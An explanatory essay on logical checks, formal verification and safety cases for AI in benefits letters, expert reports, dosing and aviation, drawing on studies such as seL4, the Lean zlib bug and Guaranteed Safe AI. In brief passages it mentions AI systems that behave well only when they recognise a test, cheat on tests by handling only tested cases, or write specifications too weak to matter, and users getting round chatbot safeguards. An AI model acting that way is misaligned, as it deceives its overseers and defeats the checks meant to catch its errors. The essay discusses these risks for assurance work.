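Lawyers often withdraw conclusions when they learn new facts. Suppose a rule bars students from a benefit, with an exception for those who work at least 20 hours a week. A caseworker who knows only that Ana is a student will conclude that she can't get the benefit, but will change that conclusion on learning that she works 25 hours a week. Rules like this are called defeasible because they apply unless something defeats them.

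A direct translation of the rule and its exception makes Ana both ineligible and eligible, as happened with Ryanair's refund policy. The usual repair is to write the exception into the rule:

student ∧ ¬works20 → ¬eligible

This removes the contradiction, but if a student's file has no information about her job, the solver can't conclude that she is ineligible, because it can't prove that she doesn't work 20 hours. A caseworker would normally apply the general rule until the student showed that the exception covered her. With a dozen exceptions, the file would have to rule out all twelve before the solver could conclude that she is ineligible.

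Other logics handle this better by treating an exception as absent until there is evidence for it. That matches how lawyers use burdens of proof, but it makes gaps in a file dangerous. Ana could lose her benefit because nobody asked about her job, and the system would still have derived the refusal correctly.

Open terms cause a different problem. In the commercial speech case, a translator could represent "more extensive than necessary" by a single variable, so that the restriction falls if the variable is true and stands if it is false. The models' opposite arguments are then both valid, and they differ only on the variable's value, which logic can't supply. Even everyday words can be open. A statute that mentions "landscaping" may or may not cover someone who installs a fountain. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) argues that large-scale training on text isn't enough to prepare models to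 settle such questions of ordinary meaning.

Authorities can also conflict. Two of the 13 US federal appeals courts may read the same statute in opposite ways until the Supreme Court settles the question. If a translator encodes both readings, the premises contradict each other and every conclusion follows. Lawyers use ranking rules, such as preferring a later statute to an earlier one and a specific statute to a general one, but these two rules conflict when the later statute is the more general one. Someone has to choose which authority prevails before the solver starts, and that choice may decide the case.

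### Checking a benefits letter

Income limits avoid many of these difficulties. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies a solver to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. Counties must send applicants a letter explaining each decision. The system, first released in December 2025, uses a language model to translate the regulations and the letter into formulas. The solver then tests whether the law, the facts and the letter could all be true together.

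One real letter ended a San Diego man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He had $2,678.41 a month, from a part-time job and unemployment payments. The relevant rule became:

income > limit → ¬eligible

With a limit of $2,082, the solver found the letter consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation involved.

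This test can miss a wrongful refusal. Suppose the county had sent the same letter to a man with $500 a month. In the published example, the letter becomes an if-then rule, not a claim about the recipient's income. The formulas would then be the rule above, an income of 500, a limit of 2,082, and "not eligible". These can all be true together because the rule covers only incomes above the limit, so the refusal would pass. To catch the error, the system would need either another rule stating who must receive benefits, which its full set may contain, or a test of whether the rule and facts *entail* the refusal.

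The facts can also be ambiguous. The hearing record lists two limits for a household of one, $1,354 normally and $2,082 for people with a special status. The San Diego man was over both, but for someone with $1,700, the verdict would depend on which limit the software took from the record.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 letters from real appeals, then reversed the decision in each to create 50 contradictory ones. The solver's verdict was right about 98% of the time. However, the errors were all artificial, and a clerk would probably notice a contradiction like "your income is too high, so you qualify". Real mistakes are more likely to involve counting the wrong income or overlooking an exemption. The study measured consistency with the encoded rules, not correctness, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that the decision in a letter that fails the check may still be correct. They also acknowledge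 that welfare law contains discretion, open standards and exceptions that their formulas can't fully capture.

### Rules for the form, statistics for the prose

Most professional documents contain both facts that a program can compare exactly and prose that it can't. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system, HAIMEDA, that checks the two in different ways. HAIMEDA helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. It runs on a local computer because the case files are confidential.

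Before the language model writes anything, the system uses logical rules to check that the file contains enough information. To describe the damage, for example, the model needs the device's category and either its type and serial number or a description of the damage and the party involved. If the file lacks this information, the system doesn't let the model write. A hospital could use the same kind of rule to stop a model from recommending cancer treatment before the genetic results arrive.

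After the model has written a section, HAIMEDA compares it with the file. It matches dates, numbers and serial numbers exactly, and uses statistical measures of similarity for whole statements. Sigloch and Benzmüller ran 100 tests of each component:

| What the system checks | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information in the file | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
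| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | 72% | 65% |

The 100% detection rate is for the easiest task, noticing that required information is missing. If the expert enters the wrong serial number, this check won't catch it because the field is filled in, and the report will match the wrong number. The detection rate falls as the checks involve more free text.

The expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. His total working time fell by 30%, although his final review took twice as long. The study measured detection and working time, but not whether the finished reports were more accurate.

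In finance, a model judge's score for the correctness of VERAFI's answers rose from 90.4% to 94.7% when its developers added formal rules to the prompt. The score measures accuracy, not validity, and the increase is fragile. The system's published search scores are all consistent with a test of 21 questions, on which 4.3 points would be less than one answer.

### The search for outcomes

None of these studies measured how logical checks affected patients, litigants or benefits claimants. The clinical studies scored reasoning without applying a logical check, so they can't show whether checked advice changes doctors' decisions. VeriCoT applied one to biomedical and tax questions but measured only whether the answers were right.

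Detection rates can't stand in for outcomes, because people may work differently once they have a checker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert working alone catches 80% of a model's false statements. A checker then catches 72%, and the expert, trusting it, catches only 20% of the rest. Together they catch:

0.72 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 77.6%

More errors would get through than before. If the expert still caught half of what the checker missed, the total caught would instead rise to 86%. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure this tendency to rely on the software, and they write that long-term studies would be needed to find out whether their safeguards prevent it.

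A trial would have to give some staff a model's advice and others the same advice with the check, then count the wrong doses or wrongful refusals that reached people. It should also count the good advice that the check blocked or delayed.

It would be easier to start with the California appeals. The hearing records include the outcome, so researchers could run the solver on the original letters and see whether it fails letters more often when a judge later overturned the decision. People who appeal aren't typical of all applicants, and a judge may overturn a decision because of facts that emerged after the letter. But the comparison would test the solver on errors that counties actually made.

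## What formal verification can guarantee in critical systems

For some software, engineers can use formal verification to prove that a certain kind of mistake never happens, whatever input the software receives. They have applied it to operating systems, compilers and aircraft, and it gives the strongest results of any logical check. For a language model in a hospital, it is difficult to find a property that matters to patients and that a proof can cover.

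### The form of the result

Every such result has the same form:

under assumptions A, model M of the system satisfies specification S

M is a mathematical description of the system, such as the meaning of a program's source code. S describes what the system must or must not do. A contains all the proof's assumptions, such as that the processor adds correctly. For the refund cap described earlier, M is the code of the gate, S is "total refunds never exceed $200", and A includes the assumption that every refund goes through the gate. Even a flawless proof can mislead if an assumption in A is false, M differs from the real system, or S leaves out something important.

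A sorting program shows how S can go wrong. Suppose a developer specifies only that the items in the output, b₁ to bₙ, must be in ascending order:

b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ

A program that returns an empty list for every input satisfies a specification that requires only that the output be in order, because an empty list has no items out of order. The proof is correct, but a clinic that used the program to sort patients by urgency would get an empty list.

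The developer forgot to require that the program keep all the elements. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, because the program could return a list of zeros. Suppose the developer also requires the output to contain the same values as the input. Given 1, 3, 3, the program could still return 1, 1, 3, which is in order, has the right length and contains the same two values. The specification has to count them:

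for every value v, the output contains v exactly as often as the input does

This requirement and ascending order together determine the output, but the specification sets no time limit. A program that tried every possible order of 20 items until it found the right one would satisfy the specification, even though it could take 77 years at a billion orders per second.

Sorting is one of the easiest useful tasks to specify, and everyone agrees on what a correct result looks like, but nobody has written a comparable specification for treating a patient well.

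### Proved software and the faults around it

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. In 2009, Klein and others proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification describes. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of low-level code were correct. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years.

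Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites HACMS, a US defence research programme that put seL4 and other verified components into real systems, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann also notes that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

A proof about source code may not hold for the running program if the compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, has a bug. Leroy therefore built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the instructions behave as the source code does. In 2011, Yang and others tested it and other compilers on randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. In CompCert they found errors in parts without a proof, but none in the verified optimisation stages, where other compilers often failed. After those errors were fixed,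 testing CompCert for about six years of processor time revealed no wrong code.

Fonseca and others found a similar pattern in 2017 when they examined three verified distributed systems. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered, but users were still exposed to all 16 bugs.

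Aviation regulators already accept proofs as evidence when certifying software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the standard for airborne software, lets a manufacturer replace some tests and reviews with formal analysis. The manufacturer must justify the assumptions behind the analysis and still test the software on the aircraft's hardware. The method must also be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, so a 99% soundness rate would not be enough.

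### A proved program with a bug

Language models may make such proofs much cheaper. In early 2026, ten AI agents built a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Lean (2026), the organisation that develops the language, presents this as a case in which a general-purpose AI converted the library autonomously, passed its test suite and proved the code correct. One of the main theorems, in simplified form, covers all data *d* smaller than one gigabyte:

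decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is a first-hand account of an attack on this program in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early. The agent then used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it fail. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the application's own Lean code. But it did find two bugs elsewhere.

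The first bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, a layer of C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. If *n* is the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps round to the beginning:

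(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which becomes 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes for a program that expects almost unlimited space. Any data beyond the 23 bytes overwrites other memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a program. When the account was published, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was pending.

The archive reader was outside M, and A included the false assumption that the runtime was correct. The theorem also doesn't fully establish that the program is correct. It covers only data that the program's own compressor produced, but an attacker can send a file made in some other way. A compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, although they compress nothing. The library has further proofs about the compression format, which presumably would not hold for such programs.

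The blogger considers the clean result for the application code more remarkable than the bugs, and that seems right. The result is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents many memory errors even in programs with no proofs.

The proof checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. Anthropic's formalization of the theorem takes 13 million lines of Lean, more than anyone can realistically review, so readers have to trust the checker. According to Computer Things, a newsletter about software, such bugs are far rarer than the other ways in which verified code goes wrong, such as a specification that misses the relevant property. Independent checkers reduce the risk further. Lean lists several versions of its kernel,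 the small program that checks each proof, and a bogus proof would have to pass all of them. They wouldn't catch a bad specification, though, because they would all use the same one.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is harder to verify than ordinary software because nobody wrote its rules. Training sets its parameters, and a verifier has to work out their combined effect. Researchers often start with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five options, which are "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

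A verification problem consists of an input region and an output property. In one that Katz and others published in 2017, the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are fast. The property is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. As with a written argument, the solver receives the negated property and searches for a counterexample:

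- the input *x* lies in the region
- the scores are the network's output for *x*
- "clear of conflict" has the lowest score

If no *x* meets all three conditions, the property holds for every situation in the region, including those no test would have covered.

The search is difficult because each of a network's 300 units computes a weighted sum and then replaces it with zero if it is negative. Each unit can therefore be on or off, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most tools avoid going through them all by calculating limits on what the units can output. Here is an invented network with two units:

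- the input *x* is between −1 and 1
- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)
- the output is *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the property is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so a simple calculation shows only that *y* is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the input region at zero. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *h*₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1. In the other half, *h*₁ is zero and *y* is again at most 1, so the property is true. The leading tools use more precise limits and many more splits.

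A proof of the ACAS Xu property rules out the serious mistake of reporting no conflict when another aircraft is approaching head-on. It doesn't establish that the network recommends turning the right way. The proof also takes the five inputs as given. If a sensor reports 3,000 feet when the true distance is 1,600, the network receives an input outside the verified region, and the proof no longer covers its advice.

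### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers measure progress in neural network verification through an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The ACAS Xu problems once took from seconds to days each, and some never finished. The 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 problems. The table shows some of the networks in the competition.

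| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the label "positive" |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores meet a condition throughout a region |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixel values change, up to all 150,528 |

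The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The problems were designed for this competition and its time limits, so that rate may not hold for the questions an engineer might ask. Even for small image classifiers, provable performance can be much worse than measured performance. One classifier labelled 57% of test images correctly, but for only 35% could it be proved that small changes to the image wouldn't alter the correct label.

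Language models are far larger than the competition's networks. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. None of those networks writes text. The sentence classifier comes closest, since it sorts sentences such as medical queries into two classes. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only what the small classifier does with them. If the language model turns a new paraphrase into numbers outside the verified region, the proof doesn't apply to it. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen proposed a method aimed at large GPT models.

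The other problem is stating the property to be proved, and more computing power wouldn't solve it. For an image classifier, "the label stays the same" has an exact meaning. But to prove that a chatbot never recommends a dangerous dose, someone would need a formula that identifies every text recommending one, in any wording, for any patient.

The verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the competition's 13 entrants returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner did so once, while Agate, an early version of a new tool, did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. Vibecheck came second without any recorded errors, although its developers had Claude write it in two months. But the judges usually don't know the right answer, so they can refute a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some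 false proofs may therefore have gone unnoticed. To catch more of them, the competition includes some problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

Even a correct algorithm may verify a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many tools treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, which can change the result for inputs close to the boundary of a property. Ladner and colleagues ran each claimed counterexample through one fixed version of the network software to make the judging repeatable, but they acknowledge that another version could give a different result in borderline cases.

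### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three components:

- a *world model*, "a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world";
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which provides a proof that others can audit, showing that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

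The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Ideally, the public would decide through collective deliberation how much risk is acceptable.

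An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An AI system chooses a patient's hourly dose of a drug. The world model is that the body clears at least 20% of the drug each hour, and the specification is that the body must never contain more than 50 mg. If *a* is the amount now and *d* the next dose, the amount an hour later is at most:

0.8*a* + *d*

Suppose a gate limits each dose to 10 mg. If *a* is at most 50 mg, the next amount is at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 mg. A patient who starts at or below 50 mg therefore never exceeds it, whatever doses the AI system chooses.

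But a patient with failing kidneys might clear only 10% an hour. Starting from 50 mg, this patient could have 55 mg after the next dose and would eventually approach 100 mg. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a world model that doesn't match this patient. A more cautious model could assume that everyone clears only 10%, which would reduce the largest permitted dose to 5 mg. That protects both patients, but the amount in an ordinary patient would level off at no more than 25 mg, which may be too little to treat the disease.

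Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for highly capable systems. Testers may miss a dangerous input, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only then. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, but engineers know much more about how steel behaves than anyone knows about how people will respond to an AI system.

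### Objections about physics, specifications and scale

Critics doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for the most serious risks. NASA's engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Their proof covered design errors in the software, but it couldn't cover other risks of the mission, such as the Martian weather or a defective transistor.

Proving that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone is harder still, because a verifier would need to predict its effects on human bodies. In 2022, a leading simulation of a cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding such proofs to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A model of the body would also need to start from accurate measurements of the particular person, and much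 of that data doesn't exist.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, also argues that the proposal only moves the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers put that effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why. He adds that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, which supports his point.

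A customer would also need to know that a proof applies to the product they are using. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily check that its circuits match the design in the proof, and the user of an online chatbot can't tell which model is answering. Inspectors could check both, but only with extensive access to the hardware and software.

Defenders reply that critics often attack a more ambitious goal than necessary. A DNA synthesiser doesn't need a model of the human body if its specification only requires it to refuse sequences on a list of known pathogens. Comparing text with a list is well within reach of current methods. This is a good reply for known dangers, but the narrower claim is easier to prove because it leaves out new pathogens, which won't be on the list, and customers who could order pieces from several companies and join them.

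The other reply is that a guarantee can be a limit on probability, so it doesn't require a perfect model. Dalrymple and colleagues include this in their definition and allow the verifier to use many possible world models at once. This answers the objection that nobody can promise zero risk. But the limit is still only as reliable as the models behind it. Let ε be the highest probability of harm if the world model is adequate, and δ the probability that it isn't. Then:

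P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose a verifier proves that ε is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance (δ) that the world model omits something important. The overall limit is then slightly above 1%, and reducing ε to one in a billion would hardly change it. Someone has to estimate δ from evidence about the world, and that estimate will usually determine how much the guarantee is worth.

### What became of ARIA's programme

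The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple led it at first. Its aims in 2024 were to show that leading AI systems could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

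ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because he expected rapidly improving general models to provide many of the abilities he needed. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into software tools for building models and proofs. Ammann, who succeeded him, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

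The programme then cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the remaining first-phase projects will run to their planned end. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA doesn't seem to have announced a system that controls a physical process under the kind of guarantee it first envisaged. ARIA's stated reasons for the change concern timing and politics, so the change leaves the original idea largely untested but doesn't show that it was unworkable.

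Eight cybersecurity projects now have funding, and their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme opened a call in September 2026 for further software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. Teams must state their assumptions and the attacks they want to prevent, and a separate team will attack each finished component. The attack on the Lean library shows why both requirements are sensible.

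According to ARIA (2026), proof confines a system to its specification, which eliminates whole classes of attack. Dalrymple hopes that proof checkers will also give AI models better feedback during training, because a model can cheat on a set of tests by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. But a model that also writes the specification could choose one so weak that a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

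### What exactly has the proof?

An announcement that a dosing assistant is "formally verified" could refer to four different things. The examples in this table are invented.

| Subject of the proof | What someone might prove | When it needs a new proof | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | For every input in a region, the recommended dose is below a limit | After any retraining | Inputs outside the region |
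| Code the model wrote | The program applies the kidney rule correctly to every value | When the code or the rule changes | Whether the rule suits the patient |
| An argument the model wrote | "Full dose" follows from the stated premises | For every new argument | Whether the premises are true, and what the model will do next |
| A gate around its actions | No order above the limit reaches the pharmacy | When the gate or the limit changes | Wrong doses below the limit, and orders that bypass the gate |

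Useful proofs about a large language model's weights are not currently feasible. A proof about an argument is feasible once someone has translated the argument into a formal language, but it covers only one case. Proofs about code and gates cover every case within their assumptions, and they remain valid when the hospital replaces the model. They also don't depend on the model being honest, because the proof checker assesses the finished code regardless of who wrote it or why.

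Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't accept this as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Explicit rules won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, such as interpreting a scan or a doctor's handwritten notes. He also warns that a tool that only gives advice can become an agent as soon as someone connects its output to software that carries it out.

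A hospital could still have a model read the patient's notes, verified code calculate the dose and a verified gate enforce the limit. If the model read a kidney value of 22 as 45, the code would correctly calculate a full dose for the wrong value, and the gate would pass it because a full dose is below the limit.

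## How a logical check can enter a safety case

A hospital that wants to use a model alongside verified dosing code and a verified gate has to combine its proofs with facts such as how often the model misreads notes and how many errors the pharmacist catches. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries do this in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

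### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can observe or measure, such as a test result, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In an invented case for the dosing system, the main claim might be that fewer than one in 10,000 orders contain a dangerous dose. Four narrower claims could support it:

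- The model copies kidney values correctly. (Evidence: a comparison with the laboratory's database.)
- The code applies the dosing rule correctly. (Evidence: a proof.)
- The rule suits the patients on this ward. (Evidence: clinical studies and a pharmacist's review.)
- Nothing else in the process leads to a dangerous dose. (Evidence: a systematic search for hazards.)

Whether this argument is valid does not depend on whether the model's own reasoning is valid. Suppose a solver confirms that every argument the model gives is valid. The hospital would still reason invalidly if it concluded from this alone that the doses must be safe. Conversely, the hospital can argue validly that a gate keeps every dose below the limit, even if the model's reasoning is absurd.

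A check on the model's reasoning enters the safety case as evidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats proofs about software the same way. Other tools produce the proof, and the safety case records the result along with reasons to trust those tools.

They also separate what evidence measures from what people want to learn from it. If the solver approved 98% of the model's arguments, someone would still have to justify concluding that the model's doses are right, which is what the hospital wants to know. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with American warplanes that returned from combat in the Second World War. The planes had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engine (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engine needed the armour, because the count left out the planes that never came back, and these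 had probably been hit in the engine. A hospital could be misled in a similar way if it judged its model only by arguments that the solver could translate, because the most difficult cases might be missing.

### Doubt about logic and doubt about the world

Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, divides doubts about a safety case into logic doubt and epistemic doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from what we know, and epistemic doubt is about whether we know enough, for example about the system's hazards and surroundings.

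Rushby proposes writing the argument of a safety case in formal logic and having a program check it, which he thinks could largely eliminate doubt about the argument's logic. Reviewers could then remove an assumption and see which conclusions no longer follow. Where a step depends on judgement, the formal version would record that an expert vouches for it and attach the expert's reasons.

That leaves epistemic doubt, which Rushby calls the main challenge. He cites his own earlier finding that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft came from flawed system requirements or from a mismatch between the system requirements and the software requirements. Proving that the code met its requirements would not have prevented these incidents. He also mentions a formally correct proof that God exists. Most readers would want to examine that proof's premises, and the premises of a safety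 case deserve the same attention.

Rushby suggests stating premises as simple limits so that they are easier to check. For example, it is easier to establish that a car always stops within a certain distance than to find the equations for how it slows down. The earlier assumption that a patient's body clears at least 20% of a drug each hour is a limit of this kind, and a doctor can dispute it without studying a simulation of the kidneys. But Rushby expects it to be much harder to show that a list of hazards is complete than to show that each item on it is right.

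### The demands of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires every step in the argument to be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true as well. Many other approaches accept a step if the narrower claims strongly suggest the broader one. Bloomfield and Rushby object that a step that falls short of guaranteeing the broader claim may hide a hazard.

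For example, a hospital might argue that its system is safe because it has dealt with outdated records and drug interactions. This step isn't deductive, because there may be other dangers. It becomes deductive if the hospital adds the claim that these are the only two dangers, but then someone has to support that claim with evidence.

Evidence rarely proves a claim, so reviewers have to judge whether it is strong enough. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) proposes a threshold for this judgment, which can differ from claim to claim. An argument is valid if its steps are deductive, and sound if the evidence also crosses these thresholds. "Sound" here means well supported, since nobody can be certain that every premise is true.

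The developers must also look for defeaters, which are reasons to stop believing a claim. One defeater in the dosing case is that the kidney value may be months old. If the developers find that this can't happen, they record why. Otherwise they have to change the system, perhaps by requiring a blood test from the past two days. They may accept a doubt they can't remove if the risk is small enough, but they have to count the doubts they accept, because many small risks can add up to an intolerable one. They stop looking for defeaters when they can't think of any new information that would change the decision.

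In the 2015 survey *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon questions how much insisting on deduction achieves. The premise "we searched for hazards adequately" makes it only likely that no hazard remains. Replacing it with "we found all the hazards" makes the argument deductive but only moves the uncertainty into the premise. Rushby replies that moving it is useful because someone then has to provide evidence that the search was complete. This seems right, in that a reviewer can see exactly which claim to challenge, but the hospital is no more certain than before that it found every hazard.

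### The unproven benefit of formal safety arguments

Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed making safety or security arguments more formal. Six claimed or implied that having a machine check the argument would justify greater confidence in its conclusion, but none provided substantial evidence for this. None provided substantial evidence that there was even a problem for formal methods to solve.

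He illustrates the limits of such checks with a fictional company called Desert Bank. Given that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, a program derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. Both premises are true in ordinary English, but "bank" means something different in each, and a program that processes only the symbol can't detect the difference.

Graydon also reviewed 45 errors that earlier researchers had found in three real safety arguments. These included 16 reasons that didn't support the claim, 10 uses of ambiguous language and 5 omissions of key evidence. None of these kinds of error was strictly a mistake of logical form, and it wasn't clear that formal logic would have helped to find or avoid them. Three arguments are a small sample, but the findings support Rushby's view that knowledge is the harder part.

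Another problem with formal logic is that managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read it. If they misunderstand the argument when they later change the system, formalising it could make the system less safe. Assurance 2.0 avoids much of this problem by keeping claims in ordinary language. Its software checks how the claims connect, and people judge whether each step follows.

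Graydon's findings leave open whether formalising safety arguments is useful, and he proposes experiments to find out. One experiment would compare how long reviewers take to look for both logical and other errors with how long they take when a machine handles the logical ones. Rushby also asks researchers to try his own proposal, which he calls speculative.

### How much a pass is worth

A hospital that uses a solver's approval as evidence needs to know how strong that evidence is. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure, which Good and Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War, is the logarithm of this ratio, with E for the evidence and C for the claim:

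weight of evidence = log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ]

A weight of zero means that the evidence is irrelevant. Using the ratio itself, the results reported earlier for VeriCoT and Amazon's checker give:

| Check | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT on logic puzzles | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| VeriCoT on biomedical questions | 26% | 21% | 1.2 |
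| Amazon's checker on policy questions | 14.9% | 1.8% | 8.3 |

For Amazon's checker, an answer is "right" if it follows from the policy. The ratio doesn't depend on how many answers were wrong before the check, unlike the 5.6% error rate among the answers the checker approved.

A pass multiplies the odds that the answer is right by the ratio. If 99% of a model's doses were right before any check, the odds would be 99 to 1. A pass from a dosing checker with a ratio of 8.3 would raise them to about 820 to 1. Getting to 9,999 to 1, or one wrong dose in 10,000, would take a ratio of 101.

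Three independent checks, each with a ratio of 8.3, would be more than enough, because their ratios would multiply to about 570. But checks that use the same translator aren't independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise looking for a different kind of evidence, which someone who had seen the earlier evidence would still find surprising if the claim were false. Running the same checker again adds little, but agreement with a pharmacist who worked out the dose separately would add much more.

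### How many cases a test needs

The hospital can also test the whole system and count dangerous doses. Suppose each case has the same probability *p* of a dangerous dose and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit on *p*, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 cases therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 47,400.

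A pharmacist would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 doses at five minutes each. Asking about each of 6,000 patients in five wordings would not reduce the work, because answers about the same patient aren't independent. The hospital would also have to start again if the supplier changed the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers can do this without notice.

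Testing alone cannot establish much lower failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take about 115,000 years to test for the rate commercial aircraft need, one critical failure in a billion hours. Yet regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers have strong reasons to believe, before testing begins, that the software contains no critical faults.

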